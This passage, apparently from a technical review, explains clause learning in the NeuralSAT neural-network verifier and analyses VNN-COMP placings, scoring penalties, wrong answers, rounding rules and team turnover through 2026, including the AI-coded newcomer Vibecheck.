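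Without such help the encoding scales poorly. When De Palma and colleagues ran Gurobi on the plain version, it timed out on 57%, 38% and 25% of the properties in the table's three networks. That test did not include Venus's dependency analysis. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses MILP for smaller networks, and Bright, a 2026 entrant, can pass selected subproblems to a MILP solver. Elena Botoeva, one of Venus's original developers, co-developed Bright.

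### NeuralSAT: recording failed combinations

NeuralSAT discovers constraints between neurons during the search, from combinations that fail. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, based it on DPLL(T), the algorithm inside many logic solvers. One half of such a solver assigns true or false to a set of variables. The other half checks whether the assignment makes sense in some branch of mathematics, the "theory" that the T stands for. In NeuralSAT each variable gives the state of one neuron, and the theory is the arithmetic of the network. After a quick attack has failed to find a counterexample, the tool repeats this loop:

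1. **Decide.** Choose an undecided neuron with FSB and assign it a state.
2. **Propagate.** Derive further states from the recorded clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. If all but one have failed, the last must be true.
3. **Check.** Test with a linear program whether the states are compatible, then bound the output. If no violation of the property is possible, there is a conflict. Otherwise, fix any neurons that the new bounds show to be stable.
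4. **Learn.** Trace a conflict back to the states that caused it, and record a clause that rules out this combination.
5. **Backtrack.** Undo the decisions that led to the conflict and continue. If none are left to undo, the property holds. If every neuron has a state and there is still no conflict, the property is false.

In the worked example, a can't be inactive while b is active, because that would require both x ≤ 0 and x > 0.5. The clause is therefore "a is active or b is inactive", which expresses the same dependency that Venus finds by analysis. If b is later made active, the clause makes a active without solving another linear program.

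To prove y ≤ 0.6, NeuralSAT can learn the stronger clause "a is active", because y is 0 when a is inactive and no violation is possible. Propagation then sets a to active, and the upper bound on y falls to 0.5. This second conflict leaves no decision to undo, so the proof is complete. Unlike Venus's dependency, which holds for every property of the network, this clause holds only for inputs that would violate y ≤ 0.6.

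Clauses also let NeuralSAT undo several decisions at once. Duong and colleagues give an example in which neuron 5 becomes inactive at the third decision and neuron 1 becomes active at the sixth. Propagation then derives a contradiction, and tracing its causes gives the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". This clause does not involve the fourth and fifth decisions, so NeuralSAT returns directly to the third and sets neuron 1 to inactive.

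Ordinary branch and bound also discards a failed subproblem, so a clause saves work only if the same combination would turn up again elsewhere in the search. Restarts make this more likely. In the 2023 experiments, NeuralSAT restarted up to three times, after 300 branches or 50 seconds, keeping all its clauses but changing the order of decisions. For a network with 62,464 neurons, Duong and colleagues calculate that a typical clause of 16 neurons blocks 2^62,448 combinations, which is only one in 65,536 of the total.

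### How much clause learning contributes

The 2023 paper tested restarts on 60 hard problems from CIFAR-10 networks. NeuralSAT proved 58 of them with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the test does not isolate the effect of clause learning. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would do little more than produce a new random order, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also compared NeuralSAT with Marabou, an older solver-based verifier without clause learning. Marabou did slightly better on the small networks and could not run on the large ones, so that comparison does not isolate the effect either.

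The 2024 paper added three features to NeuralSAT and named the result VeriStable. Parallel search handles many combinations of neuron states at once. Stabilisation tries to show that some undecided neurons are stable, given the states fixed so far. It uses the MILP encoding to tighten their ranges and concentrates on neurons with a bound close to zero. The third feature is a restart rule adapted to the parallel search. Duong and colleagues tested combinations of these features on 51 hard problems involving handwritten digits, with a limit of 900 seconds.

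| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| with stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| with parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| with parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| with all three | 48 | 330 s |

The first row already includes clause learning but solves only four problems. Most of the improvement comes from parallel search and stabilisation together. Stabilisation removes branches, and parallel search gets through the remaining ones faster. Adding restarts last solves ten more problems, possibly in part because they carry over learned clauses.

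α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same problems. However, Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, a verifier from ETH Zurich, could solve within 200 seconds, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. Over all six benchmarks in the study, five of them from the 2022 competition, VeriStable produced 440 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 432.

*Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) derives clauses differently, from a proof that a combination of decisions is impossible. The proof can show that some of the decisions played no part in the conflict. Leaving those out makes the clause shorter, so it rules out more combinations.

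### The claim that NeuralSAT needs no tuning

NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no parameter tuning, and they repeat this in their competition entries for 2025 and 2026. They mean that the same parameter values work everywhere. VeriStable has one parameter for the number of combinations processed in parallel and one for the number of neurons to stabilise, as well as thresholds for restarts. In the 2024 experiments, Duong and colleagues kept the two main parameters fixed on all benchmarks, while the competition scripts for α,β-CROWN set ten parameters for each benchmark. α,β-CROWN's default settings did poorly on the new digit problems, so Duong and colleagues gave it the settings from a similar benchmark.

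The competition is a harder test because other people propose most of the benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2025 and 2026. That version entered every regular benchmark in both years, including several that were new in 2026, and came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. These results support the claim that NeuralSAT runs well without tuning. They don't show whether tuning would improve it, though its developers expected in 2023 that it could.

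### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports a proof usually provides no evidence for it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes this as a serious gap, since the tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and users have reported several soundness bugs. When tools disagree in the competition, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

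The search contains most of what a proof needs. For the worked example, a checker would have to confirm that the bound on y holds for x ≤ 0 and for x ≥ 0, and that these two cases cover all inputs. It would not have to check how the verifier chose the split. In 2024, Duong and colleagues pointed out that NeuralSAT's record of which states led to which conflicts could be the basis for such proofs.

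*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker of this kind. The checker goes through the tree of cases and combines linear inequalities at the end of each branch. It needs no division, so it is less prone to rounding problems than the verifier. If rounding made the verifier's conclusion wrong, the check fails at that branch and the user gets a warning.

The difficulty is that a proof may need a separate entry for every case in a very large tree, whereas a counterexample is a single input. A method that always produced proofs of length polynomial in the size of the problem would show that NP = coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open question in computer science, and the answer may well be no.

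## Placings, wrong answers and the turnover of teams

Since 2023 the VNN-COMP organisers have given 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels out fifteen correct ones. In 2021 and 2022 the penalty was −100, and the fastest tool on each instance earned 2 extra points and the second fastest 1. In 2021, a counterexample that random tests or a simple attack could also find earned only 1 point.

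The speed bonus could affect scores considerably. On the aircraft benchmark ACAS Xu, nnenum and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of 186 instances in 2021, but nnenum was faster more often and scored 1,910 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,732. The organisers dropped the bonus in 2023.

To combine benchmarks, the organisers convert each tool's points on a benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's points, then add up the percentages. This gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. In 2026, PyRAT lost 3.1 points for leaving 33 of the 1,080 instances unsolved in safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, and 8.3 points for leaving one of the 12 unsolved in cersyve, a benchmark about control systems. A tool can score 100 without solving every instance, as α,β-CROWN did on Kaulen's benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers, where it solved 38 of 60. If penalties push a tool's total on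 a benchmark below zero, it gets 0 for that benchmark.

### Breadth and the placings

A tool gets no points for a benchmark it does not enter, so the total score favors tools that enter many. In 2021, Venus entered three of the eight scored benchmarks and placed seventh with 189.2 points (93.1, 67.6 and 28.5). VeriNet entered all eight and scored 705.0. It beat Venus on all three shared benchmarks, but by only about 83 points in total. The other 433 points of its lead came from the five benchmarks that Venus skipped.

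OVAL finished 123 points behind VeriNet overall that year. It did not support sigmoid functions or residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, so it missed one benchmark entirely and scored only 36.9 on another, half of which used sigmoids. On the other six benchmarks, it was about 16 points ahead of VeriNet.

Bak and colleagues gave third place jointly to OVAL and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, because the order depended on how they measured start-up time. They subtracted this time from every run, since loading software and reserving a GPU can take several seconds. ERAN started in 3.7 seconds on a CPU and 7.1 seconds on a GPU. OVAL led by 582.0 to 581.1 when they used a single correction for CPU and GPU runs, but ERAN gained speed bonuses and led by 643.4 to 581.8 when they used separate corrections.

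The table shows the six tools' placings, with scores in brackets where available. It shows only participation for 2020, which had no ranking, and for 2024. A dash means the tool did not enter. The maximum score was 800 in 2021, 1,000 in 2023, 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Tool | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | entered | 2nd (705.0) | 3rd | – | – | – | – |
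| OVAL | entered | shared 3rd (581.8) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Debona | – | 6th (201.9) | 8th | – | – | – | – |
| Venus | entered | 7th (189.2) | – | – | – | – | – |
| PyRAT | – | – | – | 3rd (585.5) | entered | 3rd (1,228.4) | 3rd (1,813.6) |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | – | 4th (547.0) | entered | 2nd (1,430.2) | 4th (1,725.5) |

α,β-CROWN came first in 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. It scored 779.7 in 2021, 930.9 in 2023, 1,566.9 in 2025 and 2,344.0 in 2026, never less than 93% of the maximum. The closest any of the six came was VeriNet's second place in 2021, when it trailed by 75 points.

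MN-BaB took second place in 2022, ahead of VeriNet, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). Debona entered only five of the twelve scored benchmarks. By then it tried VeriNet's parallel bounds first and used its own, slower bounds only when those failed.

The 2023 ranking is open to doubt. Marabou came second with 594.1 points, including 100 for proving all 200 properties of ViT, a benchmark of transformer image classifiers. α,β-CROWN proved 79 of them. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's ViT proofs were unsound because Gurobi, the commercial solver Marabou relied on, could report that no counterexample existed when one did. Brix and colleagues added a note but left the ranking unchanged. Without Marabou's 100 points from ViT, PyRAT would have come second, NeuralSAT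 third and Marabou fourth.

### Wrong answers in 2021 and 2023

In 2021, tools did not have to supply the counterexamples they claimed to have found, so the organisers could not settle disagreements directly. For the published benchmark scores, they counted an answer as wrong only if one tool disagreed with all the others. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that this tool may sometimes have been right.

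By this measure, VeriNet and OVAL made no errors, Venus made one and Debona made 14. Judging by the scores, two of Debona's errors were on a benchmark of digit classifiers and twelve were on nn4sys, which tests networks that look up positions in a database. Debona solved 46 nn4sys instances, eleven more than Venus, but penalties reduced its total there to −722 and its benchmark score to 0. Without penalties, it would have scored about 84 more points overall and still finished sixth.

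Bak and colleagues do not say what caused Debona's errors. Debona was the only entrant they list as limited to 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding is one possibility. VeriNet, from which Debona branched off, made no errors on the same benchmark, but its developers had changed it considerably since the split.

Since 2022, a tool that claims a violation has had to supply a counterexample. An "error" in the later results can therefore be a false proof or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample.

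NeuralSAT had 35 errors in 2023, its first year, because it misread the constraints in the property files. Brix and colleagues attribute all 35 to nn4sys in a footnote, but their detailed results show them in a benchmark on traffic signs. Because NeuralSAT had no correct answers on that benchmark and a score cannot go below 0, the errors left it no worse off than if it had skipped the benchmark. If those 35 answers had been correct, they would have added 83 points and lifted NeuralSAT to second place.

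### Rounding errors and the 2026 rule

Running the network does not always settle whether a counterexample is valid, because different machines can round intermediate results differently. Suppose the property is y ≤ 0.6. One tool computes y = 0.6000001 for some input and reports a violation, while another tool reports a proof. The organisers then run the network with that input on different hardware and get y = 0.5999999.

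Kaulen and colleagues came across such cases in 2025 and published two rankings. In the main one, a counterexample had to violate the property exactly when they reran it. In the alternative they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, so the counterexample above would count and the other tool's proof would become an error. The top three kept their places, although NeuralSAT fell from 1,430.2 points to 1,360.1 and α,β-CROWN rose to the full 1,600. The number of errors changed much more:

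| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Between the two 2025 rankings, every tool gained as many errors as it lost correct proofs. NeuralSAT, for instance, went from 1,382 correct proofs to 1,370, and SobolBox, which infers its proofs from samples, went from 1,122 to 740.

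Neither approach is satisfactory. An exact check can reject a counterexample that is mathematically valid but lies very close to the boundary. A tolerance changes the property itself, so that a tool can be right about the original property and still receive a penalty. Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise that the organisers adopted in 2026:

- The input has to lie exactly within the allowed set, with no tolerance.
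- The organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software, on a CPU. If it violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points and turns any contradictory proof into an error.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but it cannot be used against another tool.

In the example, the tool with the counterexample and the tool with the proof would now both get 10 points. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference output is itself rounded, so the rule makes the verdict on borderline cases reproducible but not mathematically certain.

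NeuralSAT made 94 errors, 86 on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The penalties reduced its scores on both benchmarks to 0. Without them, NeuralSAT would have earned about 140 more points and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

Ladner and colleagues do not explain NeuralSAT's 86 errors, but their figures limit the possible causes. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances and found that 418 properties hold and 662 fail. NeuralSAT answered correctly for 390 of the properties that hold, so at most 28 of its errors concern those properties. At least 58 concern properties that fail, and for each of these NeuralSAT either reported a false proof or supplied an invalid counterexample.

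Invalid counterexamples seem the more likely explanation on safeNLP. NeuralSAT's team submitted the same version of the code in both years, and in 2025 NeuralSAT had at most 17 errors on the whole regular track, which included safeNLP. But the 2026 check no longer accepted counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the allowed set. nnenum also went from no errors in 2025 to 54 on safeNLP in 2026, though its developers had modified it in between. NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench could be more serious, because the α,β-CROWN team designed that benchmark to expose false proofs. α,β-CROWN lost 17 points for its only error, which was also on SoundnessBench.

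Some errors may have gone unnoticed. In 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties in the ViT benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received 100 points for them and no penalty. Marabou's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed most properties with counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might therefore fail to reveal soundness problems. Nobody has shown ACT's proofs to be wrong, but the absence of a penalty is weak evidence that they are right.

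### Departures, arrivals and people who stayed

Twelve tools took part in 2021 and thirteen in 2026, but only α,β-CROWN, NNV and nnenum appear in both years. OVAL, Venus and ERAN were gone by 2022, although ERAN's group at ETH Zurich entered MN-BaB that year. VeriNet, Debona and MN-BaB did not return in 2023, when only seven tools took part. The organisers do not explain the departures in their reports. Poor results cannot explain all of them, since MN-BaB and VeriNet left after finishing second and third. The version of VeriNet that came third is not public, so other researchers cannot run it on newer benchmarks.

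The early teams' benchmarks stayed in use longer than their tools did. Some of the 2026 instances in Relusplitter, which rewrites networks to make them harder to verify, came from benchmarks that the VeriNet and OVAL teams had proposed. Kaulen trained the six image classifiers in his 2026 benchmark with MTL-IBP, a method that Alessandro De Palma and M. Pawan Kumar of OVAL published in 2024 with Alessio Lomuscio of VeriNet and Venus, among others.

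Several people also stayed on in other roles or returned with different tools. Christopher Brix, who developed Debona, became one of the competition's organisers in 2022, while Debona was still an entrant. In 2023 he was both an organiser and a member of the α,β-CROWN team. Elena Botoeva of Venus returned in 2026 with Bright, which she wrote with Max Peeperkorn at the University of Kent. David Shriver entered DNNF, a tool that only searches for counterexamples, for the University of Virginia in 2021. He returned in 2026 with a new verifier, Agate, this time without an affiliation.

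Bright came seventh with 1,000.5 points and no errors. Like Venus, it placed lower because of its narrow coverage. It supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 11, it scored about five points more than PyRAT, which came third overall.

Agate had 955 errors and came last with a score of 0. Shriver attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in writing out counterexamples, which made them invalid. Agate also completed 254 proofs, using plain intervals and splits on the inputs, and the bug has little to do with their quality.

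Six of the thirteen tools in 2026 had not competed the year before. They were Bright, Agate, ACT, Vibecheck, SuperSimple (the deliberately minimal program) and n2v (a Python successor to NNV). n2v came eighth with 984.5 points, behind NNV, which scored 1,149.5. SuperSimple came ninth with 665.3. All 14 of its errors were on Manino's 3-SAT benchmark, where the correct answers are known in advance.

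Six of the nine people who wrote up the 2026 competition also had a tool in it: Stanley Bak (nnenum and Vibecheck), Tobias Ladner (CORA), Konstantin Kaulen (SuperSimple), Taylor Johnson and Ben Wooding (both NNV and n2v) and ThanhVu Nguyen (NeuralSAT). Some sponsors also have ties to entrants. CEA-List, PyRAT's home institute, helped to pay for computing in 2025. MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB software that CORA and NNV need, contributed in 2025 and 2026, joined in 2026 by the company Safe Intelligence. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. As a safeguard, the organisers run every tool through the same automated system on rented machines of equal cost, and publish the raw results and scoring scripts. In 2026 they also released the evaluation system.

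### Vibecheck

Vibecheck was the most successful newcomer, taking second place in 2026 with 2,278.6 points against α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI system writes from a person's instructions.

Vibecheck combines linear bounds with adjustable slopes, in the style of α,β-CROWN, with zonotopes, star sets and MILP, all of which earlier verifiers introduced. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new". It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and was first or joint first on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of its deficit came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. nnenum, which the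 same group has developed by hand for years, came eleventh with 489.3 points.

Vibecheck had no recorded errors. For most benchmarks this means only that nobody found a counterexample to any property it claimed to have proved, but two benchmarks are stricter tests. Vibecheck answered all 100 of Manino's 3-SAT instances correctly. On SoundnessBench it completed 14 proofs, found 39 counterexamples and left the other seven instances unsolved.

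Many of the regular track's benchmarks date from earlier years, so teams can test and tune their tools on them before submitting. Vibecheck also did well on newer benchmarks. In 2026 the extended track, for benchmarks outside the regular track, included four new ones that existed only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. Vibecheck scored 374 out of 400 points on these four, compared with 400 for α,β-CROWN and 278 for PyRAT. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track.
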